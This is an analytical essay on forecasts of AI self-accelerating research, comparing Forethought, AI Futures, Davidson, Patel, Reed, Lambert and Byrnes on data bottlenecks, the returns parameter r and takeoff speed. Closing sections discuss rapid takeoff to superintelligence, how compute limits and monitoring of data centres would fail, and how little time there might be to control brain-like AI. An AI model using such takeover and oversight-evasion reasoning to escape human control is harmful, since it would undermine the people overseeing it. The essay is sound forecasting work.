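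Two tests could help separate these explanations. In the first, researchers would give agents ten times as many experiments to run on the same question. An agent that was only slow to learn should then do much better, while one with poor judgement might leave most of the experiments unused. In the second, experts would make only the few biggest decisions in a project, such as which idea to keep and which data to distrust. If the agents then produced acceptable papers, they could evidently learn enough from their own results to do the rest. OpenAI's record of interventions doesn't settle this, since "one or more" could mean a single hint or constant correction.

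Measuring how quickly judgement improves would take longer. Agents and new doctoral students could do a series of small projects, with an expert review after each one. Epoch AI ran a similar test by having people and models play the same board game ten times. If the students improved much more per review, models would be worse at the kind of learning that Patel originally thought automated research required.

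## What forecasts of self-accelerating research assume about data

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion treat AI progress as a loop. Research makes AI software more efficient, the same chips can then run more AI researchers, and the larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a simple model of this loop. The model has no separate variable for data, so anyone who expects a shortage of training data has to work out how it would affect the other variables.

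### How the loop works

Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two AIs. Improvements get harder to find once the easy ones have been made. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and then four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

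If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two AIs write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four AIs then write four and a half in just over a month. Each doubling takes 25 per cent less time than the one before. If this continued indefinitely, progress would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it sooner. Doublings get faster only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because a twofold increase would exactly cancel the doubling of the workforce.

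In practice a company would start with far more than one AI. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. It thought software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that it might double every month or two once AIs did all the research.

### The returns parameter r

How much harder improvements become is summed up in r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The time each doubling takes follows from r in four steps:

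1. If S is software efficiency and E is all the research effort so far, then S grows in proportion to E^r. Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling multiplies E by the same factor again, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did.
3. Software is now twice as efficient, so the chips run twice as many AI researchers and supply effort twice as fast.
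4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and after a first doubling of one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

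Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought divides efficiency growth of 28 per cent a year by growth in the number of programmers of about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. It trusts figures from the field of AI more. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and its estimate for computer chess is 0.8.

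Only one of the estimates concerns sample efficiency. Epoch AI measured how much practice reinforcement learning programs needed and got an r of 1.6. Those programs learned games from scratch, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly researchers can reduce the data that language models need.

After allowing for new abilities and for improvements made after training, Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed. The lower range includes values at which progress would speed up and values at which it would slow down.

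### Data inside other quantities

The model includes data under both hardware and software. When a company scales up, it uses more computation and more data together, and this counts as growth in hardware. Gains from filtering text better or writing better practice problems count as software. Neither part includes a supply of data that could run short while research effort kept growing.

The paper-writing example also assumes that every AI stays equally productive as copies become cheaper to run. In the example, a copy working with an unfamiliar technique writes as many useful papers as one working with a technique it knows from millions of web pages. This is optimistic for AIs that need a lot of data to learn anything new.

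The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more detailed, but it treats data in much the same way. It multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute", and uses this to predict how much AI can automate coding and how good AI's research taste is. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find, progress can accelerate without more chips or better coding.

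The forecasters acknowledge that their model "implicitly assumes" that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. If automated researchers improve algorithms ten times as fast, data in the model improves ten times as fast too. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the median of his forecast by hand from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo dismissed most claims about the limits of current AI but found two especially plausible, including one about data efficiency.

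The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) revised the model but kept the assumption about data. Lifland still guessed that modelling data would lengthen his timelines "a bit", at least where AI companies can't fully rely on synthetic data. The revision added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. A company that also had to write training material about each new algorithm would take even longer to benefit from it.

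In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reran the existing model in November. They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. They also made several simpler extrapolations, and they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Matching the simulations to METR's estimate partly accounts for data shortages. If a shortage was already slowing Anthropic in October, it lowered METR's figure. But the figure can't reflect a shortage that begins only once AI has moved well beyond techniques people have written about. So far the model has predicted too little acceleration, whereas a missing bottleneck would make it predict too much. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching the acceleration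 METR estimated by November.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson's September 2026 essay for Forethought deals with the shortages these models leave out. He divides them by what is missing:

- Quantity: the company needs more of what it already has, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- Quality: the data covers the right skill at too low a standard. A company might have beginners' solutions to hard mathematics problems and need experts' solutions.
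- Coverage: the data leaves out the skill altogether. Finished financial models, for example, don't show how an analyst builds one.

He doesn't expect the amount of data to hold back a software intelligence explosion, because software progress as he defines it doesn't rely on a growing supply of it. Researchers may need more and more experiments, but they can use the same data in each one.

This works if companies use better software only to run more copies of the same AI, but it is less convincing if they want each AI to be more capable. Suppose software makes training 100 times as compute-efficient, and a company uses the gain to train a better model on the same chips. If it increases model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, it will want ten times as much data. Practice material written by its AIs might supply some of that, but then the company depends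 on the quality of that material.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson thinks AIs will reach parity with people partly because people have written so much about today's methods. A model learns what a Transformer is from tutorials, forum answers and working code in many different settings, and could not learn it nearly as well from the original paper alone. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such body of material about it. AIs that matched people at using today's methods might therefore be worse than people at using the methods AI invents.

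He calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax. It comes from gaps in what the training material covers, and he expects it to affect more than model designs. AIs will probably invent better programming languages, which would make old code less useful as training material, and better ways of organising research, which would make old practice environments less useful.

The AIs could write about each new technique themselves, but because they need many examples to learn, they would have to produce a large and varied collection showing the technique in use. Synthetic data often teaches models less than human writing does, and models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than those trained on a mixture of the two. A company could avoid the need for new data by keeping to familiar techniques, but it would then miss some of the best improvements.

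Companies can reduce the amount of human-written material AI needs to learn a new concept by making training more sample-efficient, improving synthetic data, or extending how much a model can learn in context. That need ends once AI can master a concept that no person has written about. The problem therefore arises only if AI research is automated before AI can learn from as little data as people do. If human-like learning came first, an AI could learn a new technique from the inventor's notes and a few experiments.

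Current evidence hardly tests the idea, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared human experts with models that used only components people had already written about.

### The human-quality ceiling

Until now, companies have improved their data largely by getting closer to the best that people can produce. They filter out bad pages, pay experts for demonstrations and turn good software into exercises. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can easily obtain this way. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration is below the ceiling, and a demonstration by a superintelligent AI would be above it.

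Nobody has examples above the ceiling to sell. To get past it, an AI would have to think for a long time about how to design an experiment, produce a better design than any in its training data, and train on that design so it could do as well with less thought next time. Repeating this could raise the standard indefinitely, but each round takes computation that the company could have spent on something else.

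There is good reason to think this can work. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so people can already build practice environments where AI learns to find better solutions than theirs. Programs for the board game Go passed the best human players largely by practising against themselves. The method is less certain to work for research taste, which is much harder to score.

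Davidson expects a single slowdown in progress, as AI passes the ceiling. He also points out that data in many fields has been getting close to the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling may have little effect.

The ceiling still raises a problem for estimates of r. Patel and Han found that better text explained more of the past improvement in pretraining than better designs did. If r was 1.5 in the past, and half of the gains came from collecting better human data, losing that source entirely would lower r to 0.75. Davidson's conclusion holds only if AI-made data keeps improving in response to research effort about as well as human data did, even if each improvement takes more resources.

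### What a constant handicap does

Davidson argues that these problems would slow each step by roughly the same proportion. The step from the first AIs at parity to better ones might take 50 per cent longer than it otherwise would, and so might the next step. Each step would still be shorter than the last. He would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

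The formula for r lets us compare this assumption with others. The table gives the days needed for each of six doublings, which together make software 64 times as efficient. The figures are based on a first doubling that would take 30 days without any handicap.

| Doubling | r = 1.5, no handicap | r = 1.5, every step 50% longer | r = 1.5, handicap grows 30% each step | r = 0.75, no handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
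| First | 30 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Second | 24 | 36 | 46 | 38 |
| Third | 19 | 28 | 48 | 48 |
| Fourth | 15 | 23 | 49 | 60 |
| Fifth | 12 | 18 | 51 | 76 |
| Sixth | 9 | 14 | 53 | 95 |
| Total | 109 | 164 | 292 | 346 |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last. A constant handicap that makes every doubling take 50 per cent longer leaves that ratio unchanged. Halving r makes each doubling take 26 per cent longer than the last. Compared with the constant handicap, halving r makes the first doubling quicker, but the sixth takes nearly seven times as long.

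In the fourth column, the first step takes 1.5 times as long as it would without a handicap, the second 1.95 times, and the sixth about 5.6 times. Acceleration has gone, although r is still 1.5. In general, if the handicap is multiplied by g at each step, each doubling takes g × 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This is the same as having a lower r, which can be called r′:

1/r′ = 1/r + log₂ g

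For the fourth column r′ is 0.96, just below the dividing line. With r at 1.5, acceleration stops if the handicap grows by 26 per cent or more at each doubling, which would make it at least four times as large after six doublings. The threshold is 6.5 per cent with r at 1.1, and 41 per cent with r at 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed chips. How safe Davidson's conclusion is therefore depends on r, which nobody has measured well.

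A handicap might also start late. If the first two doublings in the table used familiar techniques and the 50 per cent handicap began with the third, the third would take 28 days, up from 24 for the second. Later doublings would get shorter again, but someone watching the company might see the slowdown and wrongly conclude that the explosion was over.

### Whether the handicap would grow

The handicap could well grow at first. The first technique that AI invents will probably be much like the Transformer, so people's writing about optimisation, debugging and hardware will still help. Its successor may be less like anything people have described. As human writing becomes less relevant, the company also loses the benefit of mixing it with synthetic text, which usually works better than using synthetic text alone.

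But this kind of growth has a limit. Human writing about machine learning can't become less helpful once it is no help at all, and people's mathematics would remain useful whatever replaced the Transformer. The handicap has to keep growing to keep r′ low. If the handicap rose from 50 per cent to 200 per cent and stayed there, progress would slow for a while and then accelerate again.

The AIs would also get better at producing training material. An AI that is twice as good at research may have to explain ideas that are twice as hard to learn, but it can probably explain them better too. This is the strongest reason to expect a constant handicap, although explanations might not improve at the same rate as the ideas get harder. The handicap might shrink, since Davidson expects training to become about as sample-efficient as human learning late in the explosion. In that case the doublings would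 shorten faster than r alone implies.

He also describes the paradigm tax in two ways that have different effects on the total time. In one, every new paradigm arrives without human writing, so the tax recurs each time. In the other, the AIs solve the learning problem and the tax ends permanently. If r is 1.5, the first three doublings take half the time that an explosion without limit would take. If the tax made those three doublings take three times as long and then disappeared, the total time would double.

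His limit of about twice as long is therefore believable but not especially cautious. AI will be least sample-efficient at the start of the explosion, when a delay adds the most time. If the AIs took a long time to learn their first few inventions, the delay could exceed his limit even if progress accelerated strongly afterwards.

### Progress that depended on growing scale

Past estimates of r, the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort, come from years when companies had more chips every year. The advantages of some algorithms appear only in large training runs, and researchers may have found the easy improvements at each new scale before moving on to the next. With a fixed stock of chips, they would never reach a new scale. Davidson suggests that algorithms might have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r, which he thinks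 "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

Davidson classes this as a shortage of compute, because it would arise however much data the company had. That is reasonable, but the distinction matters less for predicting whether progress will accelerate, because larger training runs used more data as well as more compute, and past records don't show how much each contributed to the discovery of better algorithms. A critic who says that progress depended on growing data may be describing the same thing as Davidson in different terms.

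Forethought offers some replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AIs could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that don't need large runs. These replies support the view that progress would continue with a fixed number of chips, but they don't show that r would stay above 1.

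Forethought lowered its range for r from 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2, and the lower range already allows for fixed chips. An r of 1.5 from the first range should therefore be roughly halved, but an r of 1.5 from the second shouldn't be reduced again for the same reason. Forecasts that look similar can reach completely different conclusions if only one includes this adjustment.

### Lossy self-improvement

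In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to build better AI, but he thinks this loop has too much friction to accelerate for long. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In Forethought's model, growth is linear when r is 0.5, the bottom of the range for fixed chips, and each doubling then takes twice as long as the last. Lambert doesn't estimate r, and he is describing AI progress in general, with companies still adding chips.

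One source of friction is that AI can most easily automate research with a single target, such as reducing a model's error on a test, while a company has to improve many things at once without damaging others. Lambert says that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, programs that searched automatically for better model designs caused great excitement but never changed his job. Claude Opus 5.5 has since chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts, but each problem had a score to aim at.

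He also doubts the model's assumption that doubling the number of AIs doubles the research effort. Copies of one AI tend to propose similar ideas, and some work has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a project can't be divided among workers, no number of them can finish it more than ten times as fast as one could. Lambert observes that one researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AIs that direct other AIs to have the same problem.

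People also decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks companies will let AIs spend less than $1 million a day optimising small parts of the work, but probably won't let them use billions of dollars' worth of computing unsupervised. He calls this a lesser source of friction, though one that better models won't remove.

Each kind of friction affects the model differently. If people take a week to approve every large experiment, the delay matters more as everything else gets faster, and eventually it limits the speed of research. If each extra copy adds less than the last, the effect is the same as a lower r. A one-off loss from duplicated work would only be a constant handicap. Lambert's examples show that all these losses exist today, but not how fast they would grow after people stopped directing the agents.

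He is more doubtful about discoveries that open up a new kind of AI, such as continual learning. He expects AI to make the industry much better at improving known methods, but not necessarily at making such discoveries. If he is right, automated researchers might rarely face the paradigm tax, because they would rarely invent a paradigm. They would also be slow to find the more sample-efficient way of learning that, according to Davidson, would end the tax.

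## How the order of events would change takeoff

If automated researchers come first, AI research speeds up before other work does, and outsiders may see little of it until a company has an AI that can learn their jobs. If human-like learning comes first, the change could start in ordinary workplaces or in a small laboratory that nobody is watching. If models keep needing far more data than people, companies can still automate common tasks one at a time. In the table, human-like learning has two columns because Patel and Byrnes expect such different things from it.

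| | Automated research first (Davidson) | Learning on the job first (Patel) | New learning algorithm first (Byrnes) | Models stay data-hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion | Gradual, over 5 to 10 years | From unimpressive to superintelligent in 0 to 2 years | As fast as companies can build training for each task |
| Place | A data centre, then the economy | Wherever customers use AI | Possibly one small group | AI companies and their data suppliers |
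| Compute | Very large | Very large, much of it spent serving users | One gaming chip | Very large |
| Work automated first | AI research | Whatever customers let AI learn | Perhaps none before superintelligence | Common tasks on computers |
| Warning | Mostly inside the company | Years of clumsy early versions | Little or none | New products, one after another |

Patel's column comes from essays he wrote between June 2025 and June 2026, before he came to expect automated research first.

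### From the data centre to other jobs

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson divides the future into three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up until AIs match people at AI research. In the second, the software intelligence explosion, AIs improve very quickly at research but perhaps much more slowly at work unlike it. In the third, they learn the thousands of specific jobs in the rest of the economy, using a sample-efficient learning method that they designed in the data centre.

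This plan depends on the learning method working outside the data centre. Davidson gives the human brain as an example of a learning method that transfers well. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. An AI company could do better than evolution because it would be aiming for transfer, and could test each method on a few real jobs as well as a wide range of digital tasks.

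But a model can practise digital tasks thousands of times in identical copies of the same situation, which Patel calls "grindability" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Many jobs lack this property, and events such as elections and court cases can't be rerun at all. Models have also improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an AI has ordered the right item from a shop. Patel thinks one reason is that Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout.

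If researchers choose a learning method for its results on repeatable tasks, the method might need repetition to learn. They could guard against this by testing each candidate method on an unfamiliar program and allowing it only one pass. It would be harder to design a test that imitates work in which the result of a decision arrives a year later and has several possible causes.

### Three hundred years in four months

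AI that learns from as little data as people do would still need some data on each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AI 300 years of experience in that job. The arithmetic is right, since 4,000 months is 333 years. It also holds if experience is counted in working years, because each person supplies a third of one.

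The cost would be manageable. Four months at 40 hours a week is about 700 hours a person, or 700,000 hours for 1,000 people in each job. At an extra $50 an hour, covering 1,000 jobs would cost companies $35 billion. By comparison, Patel estimates that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.

Three hundred years is also far more experience than a person needs to master a job. If people take three years, an AI could be a hundred times less sample-efficient and still have enough. But the recordings would be 1,000 separate four-month pieces, so none would show an accountant working through a whole financial year, or an engineer discovering two winters later that a design had failed. They also wouldn't show what is specific to one role in one firm. Davidson expects AI to learn those details by shadowing the person who does the job, as an apprentice would. To do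 that, it would have to learn from as little data as a person does.

Firms might also refuse to share their data, since it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson proposes two kinds of deal. The AI company could pay a firm more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares, because an AI trained on the data would earn money across the whole economy. Or it could train an AI that works only for that firm, which would protect the firm's advantage but slow learning, because the AI company couldn't pool the data with other firms' data.

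Either deal could fail. Owners may want to keep running their business or hold out for a higher price, and employees may resist training their replacement. Davidson relies on competition to overcome this resistance, because once one firm in an industry has switched to AI, the others will find it hard not to follow. His guess of about a year therefore applies only to competitive industries. A public hospital or a tax office faces much less competitive pressure, and physical work would also require enough robots.

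If the explosion itself takes a year, AI would be doing most of the work in competitive industries about two years after parity. Davidson expects data problems to roughly double the length of the explosion at most, which would add another year.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) predicts that this will happen with AIs that improve themselves in a data centre. He accepts that AI may automate AI research, but expects such systems to keep improving at their company's tests without getting much better at anything else.

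Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise. Programmers leave their actual work online, but for most other tasks the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that without the internet, getting models to write code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most kinds of work now lack data in the same way. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because a learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

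Reed argues that simulations can't fill the gap, partly because researchers can't score performance on a task they don't understand. An AI that has never dealt with a real restaurant can write a test of restaurant management, but it can't tell whether a higher score would mean a better restaurant. Even in programming, automatic grading is unreliable. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

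The other reason, which Reed traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information exists only once people act. For example, a simulator can't be given data on what customers will pay for a product that nobody has offered them. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within five minutes the game no longer resembles the plan.

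Davidson agrees that AI will need real-world data to do real-world jobs, and his plan includes collecting it. Cameras could record much of the data that Reed calls non-existent. The information that Hayek had in mind isn't available to people in advance either. Someone who opens a restaurant has to guess what the neighbourhood wants and then adjust the menu. An AI that learned as well as a person could do the same, and thousands of copies could share what they learned. Reed's argument is convincing against an AI that knows how to do everything before it is deployed, but Davidson's plan doesn't require one.

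A more serious objection to Davidson's plan is Reed's doubt that automated researchers could recognise a good learning algorithm without varied real problems to test it on. Past methods carried over without such testing, as the Transformer did from translation to images and robot control. An AI company could also test on some real work, including its own research and whatever its customers let it see. But the SWE-bench result suggests that a learner could pass many digital tests and still have faults that appear only in slow, messy work. Companies would have to find and fix those faults on the job, so Davidson's one year looks optimistic even if he is right about transfer.

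### Copies that learn on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described an alternative that starts with deployment. In this "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", copies of an AI do different jobs across the economy, learn as they work and combine what they have learned. Patel thought that this AI, in effect learning every job at once, might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody improved the algorithm further.

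*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how this might work by the end of 2027. A model works with a user for a week, keeping the whole week in its context, and the user then approves or rejects the result. If the user approves, the company trains the underlying model, without that context, to match the predictions the experienced copy makes with it. This technique, called on-policy self-distillation, needs no automatic test of the work and gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might give one score for the entire week. More speculatively, the model could build a simulation of the job and practise in it, which Patel calls dreaming.

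The difficult step is getting the lessons into the parameters. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. Its parameters have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Compression is useful, because a worker needs the week's lessons and not a transcript of it. But today's methods of changing parameters need many examples of each lesson. The programming tool Cursor already has a model that learns from its users, but it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns only whether a programmer will accept a suggested edit. A single office produces far less data.

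If companies solve this problem, experience will accumulate quickly. Ten thousand copies that each work one 40-hour week gain about 200 working years of experience in total. Davidson's 1,000 volunteers would need more than two months to record that much. But customers would have to let the company learn from their sessions, so the promise never to train on their data would be an obstacle here too.

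Patel doesn't expect a sudden jump or a runaway leader. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would be unlikely to see anything important that the others had missed, and that competitors would work out how new features functioned and copy them. He also expects the ability to learn to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. One commenter on Byrnes's essay hopes AIs will "learn badly before they learn well", because watching a machine teach itself might persuade people to take the risks seriously.

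Robots would probably arrive earlier in this scenario than in the others. People can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so Patel concludes that the hardware is already good enough for a lot of useful work and that the missing part is AI that learns well.

### A sudden takeoff

Byrnes expects human-like learning to come from a new kind of algorithm. He guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, allows millions of person-years for the same step.

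The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI would reach human level. Language models get there quickly by imitating what people have written, but Byrnes thinks they then have trouble going further. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, so the methods that brought it to human understanding should also take it further, with more training and a little extra research. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring to the level of a skilled player but easy to improve beyond that. Takeoff would be fast even if the AI did no AI research, and self-improvement would shorten it only a little more.

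He doubts that anyone would put such an AI to work before it became superintelligent, because the early versions would be less useful than the language models of the day. Development would also be too cheap to need revenue from customers, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by selling it. He thinks a single training run might even take the AI from those early versions to superintelligence within a week.

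The usual objection is that powerful technologies go through a long mediocre stage. Byrnes replies that some bottleneck would have to let the AI be impressive but keep it from becoming superintelligent for years, and he can't think of one. Since nobody has seen the algorithm, his failure to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that there isn't one. Even simple ideas can take a long time to get working. Patel points out that the recipe for reasoning models looks easy in hindsight, yet OpenAI took about two years after GPT-4 to release its first one.

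The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows that at least one ability to learn from little experience can go from almost nonexistent to better than most people's in half a year. However, that ability was limited to games, and the companies involved had enormous resources.

In June 2025, Byrnes thought AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, which leaves plenty of time for language models to automate AI research first. He doubts they would find the new algorithm, but says he isn't sure he would care if they did, because his worries are about what happens afterwards. Davidson's scenario could therefore end in the takeoff Byrnes describes. In that case, a large company with a huge number of chips would discover the algorithm. Byrnes expects one chip to be enough to run an AI at human speed, so the company could go from one such AI to hundreds of thousands almost immediately.

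### What a human-like learner would cost to train

Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, took about 6 × 10²³ operations. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, reproduced with the Dwarkesh Podcast text, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 within five years.

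The table compares these figures and adds a case in which human-like learning takes a thousand times the compute a brain uses. It assumes a gaming chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second.

| | Operations | Time on one gaming chip | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 6 × 10²⁰ | 10 weeks | $400 |
| One human lifetime (Greenblatt) | 3 × 10²³ | 95 years | $200,000 |
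| A thousand human lifetimes | 3 × 10²⁶ | 95,000 years | $200 million |

One reply to Byrnes is that AI becomes more sample-efficient by using more compute, so training would remain far beyond consumer hardware. The experiments on learning from less text mostly support this. In the Q Labs contest, learning from a twelfth of the text took roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much compute as using more text would have. EfficientZero V2 also needs little real gameplay only because it simulates so many extra moves.

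Byrnes answers that compute and performance would be related differently in a different kind of algorithm, so measurements on today's models can't settle the question. He is right, and training on cellular automata did reduce the amount of both text and compute needed. But without those measurements, his figure depends entirely on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and Greenblatt's estimate is 500 times as high.

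Greenblatt expected companies to soon use 10²⁷ operations for a single training run, which by his estimate is more than 3,000 times what a human brain performs in a lifetime. If an AI could learn as efficiently as the best people, using no more compute than a brain, existing data centres could make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. So he thinks AI will either remain less sample-efficient than people for some time or need more compute than a brain for each thing it learns. He expects fully automated AI research to arrive before AI matches the best people at learning on the job.

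### One task at a time

Models could also need far more data than people do for a long time to come, either because companies fail to automate AI research or because the automated researchers fail to find a way for models to learn from less data. Companies would then keep adding skills to models one by one, as Patel describes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

The pace of automation would depend on how fast training material could be produced. Reed says an engineer at Mechanize, which builds practice environments, spends a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If a job had 500 separate tasks and each needed ten environments, building them would take 5,000 weeks of work, or about 100 engineers for a year. At that rate, 1,000 engineers could cover ten jobs a year, or 200 if AI helped them work 20 times as fast. Patel expects AIs that are good at coding to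 build realistic copies of programs such as Slack and Gmail for other AIs to practise on. So automation could be quite fast even if models never got better at learning.

Automation would be very uneven. Common computer work would be automated first, and Patel notes that software had already replaced many bank tellers and travel agents before modern AI. Jobs that present new problems every day would be automated last. He counts software engineering among them and would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more useful. Household robots would also come late, since companies would have to collect demonstrations in a thousand different homes.

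Much of the computing would go into making data. Transformer cites guesses that companies already spend about 20 per cent of their compute on this, and quotes Davidson as saying, "The market economy will find a way." Reed thinks companies may find it easier to enter an industry themselves than to persuade its firms to share their data. An AI company might build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, then move on to the next industry. He concludes that holders of good data about real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and gives Ukraine and Europe as examples.

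### Limits on compute

If automated research comes first, governments would know roughly which companies and data centres to monitor, because only a few companies could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, and they would need enormous data centres to do it. But capping the number of chips wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion, which by definition speeds up through better software on the same chips. Limiting the share of its compute that a company could give to automated researchers would affect the process more directly.

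If deployed copies learn on the job, a rule that covers only training before release would miss most of the learning. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their compute to run models for users, and the new experience would come from that use. Regulators would also learn less from tests before release because, as Byrnes points out, an AI that keeps learning may later work out something it didn't understand when it was tested.

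Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known, so he expects that knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only marginally. His conclusion would hold even if a gaming chip weren't enough. At Greenblatt's figure of one human lifetime, training would cost $200,000, which many companies, universities and wealthy individuals could afford. Limits on compute would remain mostly effective only if human-like learning took hundreds or thousands of times as much computing as a brain does. Finding the algorithm might take far more compute than using it, but a limit on that research would stop working once somebody published the algorithm.

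### Time to prepare

The early signs of automated research would appear inside AI companies, where outsiders can see them only with the company's permission. METR looked for them in a study at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the best evidence from the published version. Reed thinks policymakers focus too much on what AI companies do internally, because he expects the next stage to be deployment, customer by customer, in full view. If he is wrong, policymakers who followed his advice would be watching deployment instead of the companies' internal work during the most important months.

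The most useful warning would come if AI gradually got better at learning on the job, because millions of users would notice that their AI remembered last week's work and had improved at it. In June 2025, Patel expected plenty of warning before the problem of learning on the job was completely solved.

Byrnes expects almost no time to make brain-like AI safe before it leads to superintelligence. A group with a long lead could keep its algorithm secret and test its AI step by step, but he thinks this would gain months at best. He also thinks that by the time a brain-like AI could help much with safety research, it could invent superintelligence more easily than it could make superintelligence safe. He therefore wants people to work out how to control and test brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant, starting with what neuroscientists already know about the brain.
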